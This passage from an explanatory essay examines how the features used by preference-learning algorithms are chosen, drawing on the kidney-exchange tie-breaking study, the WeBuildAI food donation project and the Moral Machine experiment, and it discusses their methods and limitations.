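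At the other extreme, 14 people chose the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer over the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank. The direct scores predict that fewer than one person in 289 would do this. Some of the 14 may have clicked carelessly, and others may have objected to the criteria but had no other way to show it because the survey required a choice. The order in which the patients appeared on screen mattered little. Freedman estimated the scores separately for each order and got the same ranking.

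### Using the scores to break ties

The survey never asked whether one healthy young patient should come before two older ones. Freedman and colleagues therefore thought it would be wrong to let the scores decide how many people get kidneys, and their algorithm works in two steps. It first finds the largest number of patients, $Q$, who can receive a transplant. It then solves the problem again, looking for the highest total score among solutions that still help at least $Q$ patients:

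$$\max_x \sum_c \Big(\sum_{v \in c} w_v\Big) x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c |c|\, x_c \ge Q$$

Here $x_c$ is 1 if the exchange uses cycle $c$ and 0 if it doesn't, $|c|$ is the number of pairs in the cycle, and $w_v$ is the score of the patient in pair $v$. A further condition prevents any pair from appearing in two cycles.

Without this limit, an algorithm that maximised the total score would have put one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank ahead of seven people, one from each of the other groups, because the direct scores of those seven profiles add up to about 0.48. Nothing in the survey suggests that participants would accept that.

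Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of the tie-breaking by simulating an exchange that matched pairs every day for five years. They ran the simulation 20 times with each algorithm. They modelled the patients on those in the American exchange where they could, and assumed that half of the proposed matches would fail, as real ones often do for medical or practical reasons.

Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the adjusted one matched the top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones. In an exchange that runs every day, breaking ties can have a large effect on a patient's chances. Since the total barely changed, almost all the extra transplants for preferred patients would otherwise have gone to other patients.

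The scores mostly affected people who were already hard to match. A patient with blood type O can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs that include either have few possible partners. Many of them went unmatched in the simulated exchange, and the scores determined which ones. Pairs with easier combinations of blood types got matches at similar, high rates under both algorithms, so an older heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type would have lost little.

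The last simulation tested whether the exact scores mattered. Freedman and colleagues replaced them with numbers that kept the same ranking but were almost equal, running from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed. In the simplest ties, where one patient competes with one other, only the ranking matters, because any difference in score decides the tie. With more patients, the size of the gaps can matter. Suppose one solution saves the top- and bottom-ranked patients and another saves the second- and third-ranked. The first solution has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.339), but the second does under the nearly equal ones (1.997 to 1.993). Such cases were evidently too rare in the simulations to have much effect.

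This is reassuring, since the exact size of a Bradley-Terry score is weak evidence of how much a patient matters. But the ranking depends on which features are in the profiles. A fourth feature, such as whether the patient has dependents, would have split each of the eight groups in two, and a 70-year-old raising a grandchild might have moved above some of the 30-year-olds.

### What the open question achieved

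Freedman and colleagues present their method as a compromise between two ways of building moral judgment into a machine. One is to program it with an ethical theory, but then somebody has to choose the theory. The other is to let it learn from examples, but it may pick up prejudices or irrelevant patterns. They take the features from the public and let the algorithm learn only from those, which they hope makes the choice of features less arbitrary and the results easier to explain.

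The open question gave the researchers better grounds for their list of features than their own intuitions would have. Even allowing for the prompt's influence, many people thought a patient's age and health should affect priority before they had seen a profile that mentioned either. The answers also included features that a medical committee might not have raised, such as dependents and criminal records.

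Naming a feature without prompting is good evidence that a person thinks it relevant, but not naming it is much weaker evidence that they think it irrelevant. The 82 or so people who didn't mention dependents may have thought them irrelevant, run out of boxes, or not thought of children while reading about a transplant list. Freedman and colleagues say that their results show what occurred to people during the survey, and that this may favour features with an obvious link to medicine. Such a list is therefore better for discovering candidate features than for ruling them out, but the researchers used it for both. A follow-up survey could have asked people directly about each of the eight categories, which would have taken a few minutes and ensured that they considered dependents as well as age.

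The survey question also didn't match the system it was for. It described people waiting for a kidney from a stranger, whereas a patient in an exchange brings a donor. This raises questions that don't come up on an ordinary waiting list. For instance, a donor may give a kidney in an exchange that collapses before the donor's friend receives one. A proposal to revise the American exchange's weights would give such pairs extra credit, and many people would probably agree that they deserve it. Participants who were thinking about a waiting list had no reason to suggest this feature.

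Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. They say a real system would need more than two values for features such as age, and expert advice on questions such as the outlook for somebody with skin cancer in remission. It would also need to involve patients, donors and hospital staff. The 289 participants had to guess whether cancer in remission would shorten a patient's life, so their answers partly reflect their medical knowledge.

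### How health economists build a list

Health economists have the same problem when they run discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between treatments or services described by a few attributes. Much of their guidance recommends starting with interviews or focus groups. *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health*, which reviews the methods in use, quotes an influential 2012 paper by Joanna Coast and colleagues. They argue that attributes drawn from qualitative research are often richer because the underlying data are more complex and nuanced. *Developing attributes and attribute-levels for a discrete choice experiment* reports their warning that relying on published literature alone is easier but may miss important attributes. That study, on health insurance in rural Malawi, used the literature to suggest candidates and held that the local population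 must also consider them important.

In an interview, unlike an online survey, researchers can ask follow-up questions. If someone says that a patient's drinking should count, they can ask whether it should still count if the patient had stopped, or if the drinking hadn't caused the disease. The answers might lead the researchers to replace "drinks per day" with "chance that the transplant succeeds", or to include both. In the kidney survey, the researchers asked for written reasons, which helps somewhat, but they couldn't ask participants to clarify their replies.

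Researchers who use interviews to find features still have to shorten the list. In *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch*, researchers in India and Nigeria held focus groups and interviews with women and interviewed family planning providers. For the Indian survey, three team members read summaries of the discussions and drew up a shorter list based on what mattered to the interviewees, what was technically plausible and how many attributes a survey could hold. They then reviewed the list with the patch's lead developer. *Factors affecting retention of allied health professionals working with people with disability* cites Coast and a co-author on the tension between interviews, which are meant to give a deep understanding of people's views, and choice experiments, which reduce that understanding to a handful of brief descriptions.

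Under later guidance, researchers should report how they narrowed the list of features. *Patient Preferences for Multiple Myeloma Treatments*, a study of people with a blood cancer, follows recommendations to describe the participants, the interview guides, the analysis and the reasons for each choice. The kidney study does fairly well by that standard. Together, the thesis and the articles give the full questionnaire, the coding procedure and the reason for stopping at three features. They omit the original answers and the discarded categories, which someone would need to try narrowing the list differently.

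Practice is more mixed than the guidance. *Patients’ preferences for primary health care* looked at how researchers chose the attributes in published choice experiments. Ten studies used existing literature, eight used interviews, focus groups or similar methods, and three used expert advice. Some used more than one source.

The kidney study could borrow only so much from this work. Most of these surveys ask people what they want from a treatment, clinic or insurance plan they might use themselves, so an attribute belongs on the list if it matters to them. Whether a stranger's drinking should affect her place in a queue is a different kind of question. An interviewer would have to find out both what people care about and what they think a fair policy may consider.

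### Typing in the features of a dilemma

In a more recent study, *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had each participant both name and weight the features. Participants read short moral dilemmas, each with five empty boxes for features that the person in the story should consider. They then divided 100 points among their features, gave a reason for each, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. A participant who thought that dependents mattered could write that down and give it 40 points. In the kidney study, some people proposed dependents as a feature, but the weighing was done by a different group, who were not shown that feature.

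The points are also easier to interpret than a Bradley-Terry score, because each person assigns them to say how much each feature matters. But if one person gives 40 points to "family" and another gives 30 to "the children's welfare", somebody has to decide whether these are the same feature before averaging them. This would require the kind of coding that Freedman and colleagues did on their first survey.

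Kilov and colleagues wanted to compare people's answers with those of six large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, rather than measure public opinion. They recruited 22 people for each of two experiments and kept the best answer to each dilemma, judged partly by how persuasive its reasons were. Almost 600 other participants in each experiment then compared pairs of answers without learning how common any of the features was. The results are evidence about which answers people find convincing, but they don't show which features most people would name.

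The dilemmas in the first experiment made the relevant features more obvious than those in the second. The first experiment used published examples. In one, a doctor with enough medicine for one patient must choose between a child "who has a longer life ahead" and an elderly person who may have more family depending on them. The story names both features and almost explains why they matter, so a participant could fill two boxes by copying them out. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new stories full of irrelevant detail. In one, a man has to decide whether to turn off his dying grandmother's life support, and readers also learn that she has blue hair and that the day is cold.

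In the first experiment, which used published dilemmas, judges rated four of the six models better than the human answers at picking out the relevant features. In the second, which used new dilemmas, no model did significantly better and three did worse. The differences were modest, since the highest-rated model in the first experiment would win about 58% of comparisons with the human answer and the lowest-rated in the second about 41%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about newer systems. The second experiment also used different stories, different human answers and mostly British judges, any of which may have contributed to the change. Professional philosophers, whose answers Kilov and colleagues included only in the second experiment, did no better than the other human participants.

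Kilov and colleagues explain why a tidy story makes the task easier. Readers expect a writer to mention only what is relevant, so they assume that any detail in a short moral dilemma matters. The same applies to the second kidney survey, where every profile mentions alcohol. A participant who had never thought of drinking as a reason to refuse somebody a kidney could reasonably infer that the researchers did.

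## Features drawn from stakeholders: the food donation study

Lee and colleagues recruited people who already took part in the system the researchers wanted to automate, whereas the people who proposed features in the kidney study were online workers imagining a policy for strangers. At 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, an employee called a dispatcher decides which food pantry, shelter or other nonprofit should get each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place.

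Under this arrangement, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, though nobody had planned it that way. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) describes interviews with the manager who was then choosing the recipients. She found it easy to send food to the same place twice. She also said she might favour a nonprofit because its staff were easy to reach by phone, or because "a kid smiled at me the last time I was there".

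Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but favours nonprofits in those areas. Sending it to needier places may mean longer drives, which volunteers can turn down. The staff were unsure how to balance even distribution against volunteers' time, and the study asked the people involved to decide.

### From interviews to eight features

The features came from the 2017 interviews. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo say they spoke to 31 people, although their table of interviewees lists 26: the manager, four donors, five volunteers, five employees of recipient organisations, five clients of a food pantry and six members of the public.

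Each interview began with open questions about how to distribute donations fairly. The interviewers then showed handouts describing three possible algorithms. One picked the nearest recipient, one picked at random with equal chances, and one picked at random but gave needier recipients better chances. The interviewers also asked people to rank a prepared list of possible signs of need, including an organisation's budget and size, whether its clients belonged to a minority, and whether they lived in a food desert (an area with poor access to fresh food). The handouts were meant to start a conversation, and people could suggest their own ideas. But if an interviewee mentioned neighbourhood income, it is hard to know whether she would have thought of it without the list.

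Some interviewees objected to ranking need at all. Three of the five volunteers preferred equal chances, and one thought that any organisation willing to cut the rotten parts off donated food must need it badly. Three of the five recipient employees refused to rank the signs of need. One didn't know whether it was more important to help people who had been hungry "for 10 years or 10 weeks". Another pointed out that organisations serving children already get more funding, and that a neighbourhood's average income may not reflect the needs of people forced to move by gentrification.

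The table compares the features people raised with the eight that Lee and colleagues kept for WeBuildAI because people mentioned them often and reliable data existed for them.

| What people raised | What the algorithm used |
|---|---|
| Distance from donor to recipient | Expected travel time, from 0 to over 60 minutes |
| How poor the clients are | Median income and poverty rate of the clients' neighbourhood |
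| Clients' access to fresh food | Official food access level of the neighbourhood |
| Size of the organisation | Number of clients served each month |
| Who has gone without, and how regularly food arrives | Weeks since the last donation, and donations in the past three months |
| Kind of food | Whether the donation is common (bread, produce) or uncommon (meat, dairy, prepared meals) |
| How fast the recipient can hand food out | Not used |
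| The recipient's other funding | Not used |
| What a recipient's clients like to eat | Not used |

Unlike the other features, the kind of food is the same whichever nonprofit receives the donation, so it can't by itself favour one recipient over another. It can only change how much the other features matter, as when a participant might accept a longer drive for meat than for bread. For participants who took the kind of food into account, Lee and colleagues therefore fitted two models, one for common donations and one for uncommon ones.

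An employee of a food pantry suggested considering how fast a recipient can distribute food. Lee and colleagues list this among the features that stakeholders thought important, but they don't say whether they dropped it because too few people mentioned it or because they had no reliable data. Speed matters a lot when food is about to expire. A pantry that doesn't open until Thursday, for example, is a poor choice for bread that goes stale on Wednesday. The number of clients is a partial substitute, since a pantry with 500 clients a month will probably distribute a carload faster than one with 20.

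The measures of need also describe neighbourhoods rather than the people who collect the food. Neighbourhood data is easy to obtain, but it has the problem with gentrification that the recipient employee raised. Three of the eight features (income, poverty and food access) overlap heavily, which affects how much need counts in total.

Lee and colleagues also deliberately left out each recipient organisation's type, such as shelter or food pantry, and its address. They thought that either fact might suggest the race, gender or age of the organisation's clients and bias participants' answers. The reason was not a lack of data, since dispatchers plainly know both facts.

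Excluding the type of organisation also rules out some legitimate reasons for choosing a recipient. If children's organisations already get more funding, that might justify sending food elsewhere. One of the recipients in the study was an animal shelter, and a participant who thought people should eat before animals had no way to say so.

Hiding addresses also doesn't remove the effects of distance. In the 2017 interviews, a Black volunteer objected to choosing the nearest recipient because Black neighbourhoods were far from the donors and would be "pushed out" again. Without addresses, participants couldn't mark down a neighbourhood because of its reputation, but travel time stayed on the list of features, and a model that weighted it heavily could still send less food to distant neighbourhoods.

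### Two ways to build a personal model

The study had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: the three employees of 412 Food Rescue who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Everyone except the employees had answered an email from 412 Food Rescue. Over a year, 15 of the 23 completed all the individual sessions.

Each participant began with 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. For each comparison, a web application generated two possible recipients by choosing random levels for the features, leaving out improbable combinations such as very high income with very high poverty. Participants chose which recipient should get the donation and explained their thinking aloud. Lee and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's answers.

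In the next session, each participant wrote a scoring rule by laying out printed cards for the features and assigning points to them. They could assign points in steps, for example by giving every drive under 20 minutes the same points. They then tried their rule on three to five new pairs and adjusted it if they disliked the result. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

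Finally, the 15 participants who stayed to the end chose which model would represent them. The researchers called the two "Model X" and "Model Y" so that nobody would pick one just because a computer had produced it. Each participant saw graphs of both models, how well each model predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons, and every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant.

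Ten participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. For the 14 participants with full results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the fresh answers and the handwritten rules 78%. This comparison probably overstates the learned models' advantage, since they were trained on the same kind of question used in the test, and many participants had updated them more recently than their rules. Even so, two volunteers' handwritten rules did much better than their learned models (80% against 56%, and 88% against 68%).

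Most of those who preferred their own rule did so because the learned model had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as giving steadily more weight to larger organisations. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations, which a single weight on size can't represent. Lee and colleagues tried a version that allowed curves, but it predicted answers slightly less well, probably because it had more numbers to estimate from the same few answers. One recipient employee chose his own rule, which predicted only 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case choices.

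### How the method changed people's priorities

Writing a rule led some participants to change their minds. One volunteer, V1, had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. When assigning points for size, V1 decided that it shouldn't matter, then used the next round of comparisons to test that principle.

A learned model could have given size a weight near zero both before and after this decision, at first because V1's choices sometimes favored larger size and sometimes smaller, and later because V1 thought size was irrelevant. The sessions with V1 showed this difference, which would not have been visible from the weights alone.

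F3, one of the three employees, expressed different priorities under the two methods. The comparisons reminded her of real deliveries, and she concentrated on practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote a rule, she favoured income and poverty, which she later described as more idealistic. In the end, she chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

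Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules encourages abstract thinking, while comparisons bring concrete cases and feelings to mind. Other participants' remarks fit this explanation. V1 called writing the rule "robotic", and a recipient employee found it easier than the comparisons because it took the emotion out. But everyone did the comparisons first, so some of the change might have come from having more time to think. With so few participants, the study can show that the two methods sometimes give different answers, but not how often.

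It's also unclear which of F3's models better represented her moral views. The comparisons may have reminded her of real constraints she had ignored while writing a rule, or they may have brought back the working habits that had helped produce the lopsided distribution. F3 saw both models before she chose, so she could at least judge between them. In a study that used only comparisons, she would not have learned that she might have answered differently under another method.

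### How the models voted

Once each participant had a model, the models ranked the possible recipients for every donation, and the Borda rule turned those rankings into points.

Lee and colleagues asked participants whether every group should have an equal say. All but one thought influence should depend on a group's role. On average, participants gave 46% of the vote to the staff of 412 Food Rescue, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly all gave the staff the largest share, because the staff know the whole operation. Nearly all, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share or one tied for smallest, because a donor's involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

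These shares can change who gets the food. Suppose three pantries are available, one near the donor, one at a middling distance and one far away in a very poor area, and that everyone within a group ranks them the same way:

| Group | Votes out of 100 | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Near | Middle | Far |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Far | Middle | Near |
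| Volunteers | 19 | Near | Middle | Far |
| Donors | 11 | Middle | Far | Near |

The near pantry gets 2 × 46 points from the staff and 2 × 19 from the volunteers, for a total of 130. The middle one gets 111 and the far one 59, so the near pantry wins. If each group had 25 votes instead, the middle pantry would win with 125 points, against 100 for the near one and 75 for the far one.

Each group divided its votes equally among its members, so the three employees had about 15 votes each, the eight recipient organisations had three each, and the donors had fewer than two each. F3's choice between a model that stressed travel time and one that stressed poverty affected about 15% of the total vote, as much as five recipient organisations had combined.

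The staff were given the most influence even though their decisions had produced the lopsided distribution. The imbalance seems to have come more from the limits of memory than from their values. The manager had said in 2017 that she wanted to spread donations widely but had trouble recalling which nonprofits she hadn't helped in a while, which a computer can easily track. When Lee and colleagues averaged the models in each group, the staff put the most weight on travel time and time since the last donation. The other groups weighted everything except organisation size roughly equally.

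The researchers chose the voting rule themselves. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for rules that would usually give the same result on people's true rankings as on a model's imperfect predictions of them. They proved that the Borda rule is robust to prediction errors in this sense, and that a large family of rules based on majorities between pairs of options is not. The rough intuition is that a few wrong predictions can reverse a narrow majority but usually shift a Borda total only slightly.

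Participants mostly liked the rule when the researchers explained it, and some compared it to democratic voting. But three people said they found it hard to think of an alternative, so their approval isn't strong evidence that they would have chosen it.

### Testing the algorithm on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' own. They used the Gini index to measure how evenly each spread the food. The index is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

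| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate of recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance per delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The half of organisations that received least got about 5% of the donations when dispatchers chose the recipients, and about 20% when the algorithm did. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas without making the drives longer. The dispatchers had often chosen whichever nonprofit came to mind, rather than trading fairness for short drives, so there was room to improve on both fairness and distance.

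A program that chose recipients at random scored 32 on the Gini index, so it spread donations more evenly than the algorithm did. Evenness alone doesn't show that the stakeholders' views improved anything. The better evidence is that the algorithm favoured poorer areas, which random choice doesn't do.

Even this doesn't separate the effect of the participants' weights from the effect of using a computer. To do that, Lee and colleagues would have needed a third algorithm that used the same eight features but with weights nobody had voted on, such as equal ones. Any algorithm that uses both distance and time since the last donation will tend to spread food around without sending it very far.

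The simulation was also easier than real life. It ruled out nonprofits that were closed or couldn't take the kind of food on offer, but it assumed that every other nonprofit would accept and that a volunteer would always make the trip. In practice, dispatchers had to deal with unanswered phones, and one volunteer who often brought her son along said in the 2017 interviews that there were parts of the city she didn't like taking him to. Problems the simulation left out probably account for some of the difference between the dispatchers and the algorithm.

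The Gini index here measures how equally donations are spread across organisations, not across the people they serve. Suppose one pantry has 20 clients, another has 500, and each receives four carloads of 60 meals. This distribution is perfectly equal by that measure, although the first pantry has 12 meals for each client and the second has about half a meal. The researchers chose this measure, but a participant who cared about equal shares for hungry people might have wanted a different one.

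### What the stakeholders decided and what they didn't

The participants had more control than the public did in the kidney study. They set their own weights, inspected and corrected their models, and decided how much influence each group would have. They could give a feature no weight, as V1 did with organisation size.

Participants in WeBuildAI could give zero to any of the eight features on the list, but they couldn't add one. A recipient employee who thought that distribution speed should matter would have had no way to include it. In 2017, the pantry client C1 had suggested that people could vote on which factors should measure need, but the WeBuildAI participants never held such a vote. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their own views may have influenced how they interpreted the interviews. They planned an online system where participants could comment on the features, the stakeholder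 groups and the measures of success.

A feature missing from the algorithm could still affect a decision, because the dispatcher saw the algorithm's top twelve recommendations and made the final choice. Almost all participants were glad of this. F3 gave the example of knowing that somebody at one nonprofit loves peaches and makes peach pies. But the same discretion lets a dispatcher go back to giving donations to whoever answers the phone first.

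Participants said taking part made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. One donor said he found it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. That is a good reason for him, but it wouldn't help a nonprofit that had never met them. One volunteer, V6, trusted 412 Food Rescue less after seeing that the staff's average model gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the features she cared about most. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped build it.

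Lee and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out the clients who eat the donated food. The study asked about how the service operates, and clients generally don't know that a particular item came through 412 Food Rescue, so they have no experience of the trade-offs between stakeholders. For privacy reasons, the organisation also had no contact details for them, and some had no regular access to email or a phone. The researchers relied on the staff of recipient organisations to speak for their clients, and said they would try to include clients in later work.

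There were practical obstacles, but they could be overcome, since Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had interviewed five clients who were waiting at a pantry. Clients' unfamiliarity with deliveries is a reason not to ask them how far a volunteer will drive, but a weaker reason not to ask them whether a poorer neighbourhood should come first.

The 2017 interviews also give some reason to doubt that staff can stand in for clients. All five clients thought the fairest system would favour needier recipients. Most of the recipient employees agreed at first, but three of them then declined to say how anyone should rank need. Five people from one pantry can't represent all clients, but their answers show that the two groups may disagree. Racial representation was also limited in WeBuildAI, where all the participants were white except one, who was Asian, so nobody in the position of the Black volunteer from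 2017 had a vote on how much travel time should count.

### What happened after the study

Lee and colleagues built their tool into the software that 412 Food Rescue was using and named a field trial as their next step. The organisation later got a simpler algorithm for recommending recipients. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes this feature, called Suggested Nonprofits, on its platform, which 412 Food Rescue and other food rescue groups use. The work began as a partnership with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Min Kyung Lee, the lead researcher on WeBuildAI.

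Suggested Nonprofits first removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food. It then moves up the list those that are close to the donor or haven't received anything in a while. Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention personal models or votes in describing the tool, so the product doesn't seem to include the participatory part of WeBuildAI. Dispatchers still make the decision, and Food Rescue Hero's *People over algorithms* presents this as deliberate, since such choices rely on relationships and knowledge of the community.

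Distance and time since the last donation are also the two features that the staff had weighted most heavily in 2019. The measures of need that V6 cared about are missing. Food Rescue Hero says it wanted to include food insecurity by zip code, but the figures weren't available everywhere its partners work. A feature in the original study needed reliable data for only one city, while a feature on a shared platform needs it for the whole network. WeBuildAI had used census figures for income and poverty, and Food Rescue Hero doesn't explain why those wouldn't have worked instead.

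An earlier tool on the same platform gave dispatchers a map of possible recipients. Food Rescue Hero interviewed its partner organisations about what the map should show, and dispatchers can now filter it by a nonprofit's size and category, such as housing site or food pantry. Category is one of the two facts that Lee and colleagues hid from their participants to avoid bias. But dispatchers may have a good practical reason to want it, since a housing site and a pantry can handle different amounts of food.

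Food Rescue Hero (2024) reports that within a few months of Suggested Nonprofits being widely available, more food was going to nonprofits that had previously received little. The company gives no figures and is describing its own product, but one would expect this result from a list that moves neglected recipients towards the top.

*A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, by other researchers, describes a system for deciding which of the service's volunteers to notify about a delivery. Alexandros Psomas, who worked on WeBuildAI, also helped develop another organisation's platform for sending rejected truckloads of food to food banks. According to *Automating Food Drop* (2024), the researchers chose its matching algorithm based on theoretical results and experiments.

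Since May 2025, 412 Food Rescue has also used a large language model tool to analyse volunteers' written feedback. *RescueLens* (2025) reports that the tool had processed more than 1,200 comments and helped organisers see which problems were most pressing. The tool doesn't choose recipients, but it may help with a problem from the 2017 interviews. One volunteer said then that she was learning what different nonprofits needed but kept her messages to the manager short because the staff seemed so busy.

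## Features chosen by researchers: the Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues wrote the Moral Machine's list of features themselves and presented it to about 2.3 million people, whereas Lee and colleagues took their features from interviews with people who ran or used the food rescue service.

Every question on the Moral Machine site describes a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. In one published example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy riding in the car. Visitors see each outcome as a picture. The site opened in June 2016, eventually ran in ten languages, and collected answers from 233 countries and territories.

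### How the site builds a crash

Each session has 13 crashes. Twelve of them test six factors, two crashes per factor: species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. Three more factors also vary in these crashes: whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether that group is in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The remaining crash is completely random.

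To build a crash that compares ages, the software picks a number from one to five and draws that many pairs of characters, such as a boy and a man, or a woman and an elderly woman. It puts the younger member of each pair on one side and the older on the other, so the two groups match in size and gender. This is much like the philosophers' contrast test, except that the groups may also differ in where they are and whether they are crossing legally. The software varies those details at random, so over many crashes neither age group is favoured.

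Awad and colleagues calculate that the six main factors allow about 1.42 million pairs of groups. Each pair has 18 versions, which vary in which group the car will hit if it stays on course (two options), who is inside the car (three options), and the crossing signals (three options). That makes roughly 26 million possible crashes.

The 20 characters include criminals, doctors and pregnant women. The published article says that these characters had no link to any of the nine factors and mostly made the crashes less repetitive. But according to the supplement, when the software built a crash to test "social value", it classed criminals and homeless people as low, ordinary men and women as neutral, and executives, doctors and pregnant women as high. For the published estimate of social status, Awad and colleagues used only the comparison between executives and homeless people, although they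 say that including the others gives a similar result.

They add that the labels refer to how people are widely perceived, and say they don't endorse valuing anyone above anyone else. But the team had ranked pregnant women above other women in "social value" before any visitor took part.

### Where the nine factors came from

Edmond Awad explains most of the list in his master's thesis, *Moral Machine* (2017). He says that earlier research on self-driving cars had considered only a few of the possible factors, and that the number of lives can't be the only one. He suggests that people may also care whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are obeying the signal. They may also prefer a car that does nothing to one that swerves, since an earlier study had found a strong preference for inaction when a human was deciding.

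Finally, he asks whether age, gender, fitness and social status matter, to the extent that they "might factor into perceived survival likelihood and/or value to society". The passage doesn't mention pets. The published article cites earlier surveys on two of the factors, sparing more lives and sparing the young.

Survival likelihood is an odd reason for including fitness, because everyone the car hits in these crashes is certain to die, athletes included. The team had apparently considered using uncertain outcomes. The magazine article *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values* describes the week in 2015 when Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon came up with the idea for the Moral Machine. Rahwan's notes from one of those days include the number of people on the road, the number in the car and the "odds of dying". The site varied the first two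 but not the third. Awad and colleagues later wrote that treating outcomes as certain was technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

The site also had to attract a huge audience. Awad says this required something short and visually engaging that would show visitors how they compared with other people. Every factor therefore had to work as a small picture. This might explain why religion was left out, since it is hard to draw, but it doesn't explain why race and disability were left out.

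Awad and his colleagues give no reason for leaving out race, religion or disability, either in the published article, in the supplement's account of how the software builds crashes, or in the thesis chapter about the site. They may have thought such questions offensive, or worried that a large dataset would lend authority to prejudice. But they asked about women, large people and homeless people, so that worry alone doesn't explain which features they left out. Freedman and colleagues at least noted that race was missing from their kidney profiles and said what its absence prevented. The *Moral Machine* page on Rahwan's website recommends Bonnefon's book *The Car That Knew Too Much* (2021) for the full story of the experiment, so the book may give the team's reasons.

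### Measuring the effect of one factor

Awad and colleagues report one number for each factor, its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, this is the average difference between a younger group's chance of being spared and an older group's chance, taken over all the combinations of other factors in the study:

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \sum_t p(t)\,\Big[P(\text{spared} \mid \text{younger}, t) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{older}, t)\Big]$$

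Here $t$ is one combination of the other factors and $p(t)$ is its weight in the average. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two kinds of crash. When there are no crossing signals, visitors spare the younger group 80% of the time and the older group 20%, a difference of 0.60. When there are signals, some visitors decide based on who is crossing legally, and the figures are 69% and 31%, a difference of 0.38. If the two kinds of crash have equal weight, the AMCE is the average of the two differences, 0.49. Different weights would give a different AMCE.

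The real AMCE for age is also 0.49. Visitors spare exactly one group in each crash, so the two probabilities add up to one and are about 0.745 and 0.255. Visitors therefore spared the younger group in roughly three out of four crashes.

Very different populations can produce the same figure of 0.49, so it can't be read as the share of people who favour the young. In one such population, 74.5% of people always spare the younger group and the rest always spare the older, so they disagree about which age group to favour. In another, 49% always spare the younger group and the other 51% think age is irrelevant and choose at random, so they disagree about whether age should count at all. The AMCE doesn't distinguish between these populations because the younger group is spared 74.5% of the time in both (in the second, 0.49 + 0.255 = 0.745).

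"Young" also covers more than children. A crash scenario that tests age can pit children against adults, adults against elderly people, or children against elderly people. The 0.49 is an average over all of these, and visitors may well have felt more strongly about some than others.

### What visitors preferred

This table lists the factors from the largest effect to the smallest.

| Factor | Whom visitors tended to spare | Strength |
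|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Strong |
| Number of lives | Larger groups over smaller ones | Strong |
| Age | Younger people over older ones | Strong (0.49) |
| Law | Legal crossers over jaywalkers | Moderate |
| Social status | Executives over homeless people | Weaker but clear |
| Fitness | Athletes over large people | Weaker but clear |
| Gender | Women over men | Weaker but clear |
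| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak |
| Intervention | The group that survives if the car stays on course | Weak (0.06) |

An AMCE of 0.06 means that visitors let the car stay on course about 53% of the time. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports this as no bias towards inaction, which is a slight overstatement. In an earlier manuscript of their article, Awad and colleagues said that the last two preferences in the table seemed too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates, but they dropped that sentence from the published version.

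The supplement suggests that the published effects may be a little too small. Visitors could press a button to read a description of the people in each picture, and every factor had a larger effect among those who did. Some of the others may not have recognised certain characters, such as the executive, from the small drawings.

Awad and colleagues also used the completely random crashes to see how people treated individual characters. Visitors were most likely to spare a baby in a stroller, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. A lone girl's probability of being spared was 0.15 higher than a lone adult's. That difference is much smaller than the 0.49 for age, but these crashes were different because the choice might be between a lone girl and five other people.

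Near the bottom of the ranking, visitors were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog, and only cats ranked lower than criminals. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, cited this result to Scientific American as an example of the public suggesting something unethical.

### Why use a fixed list

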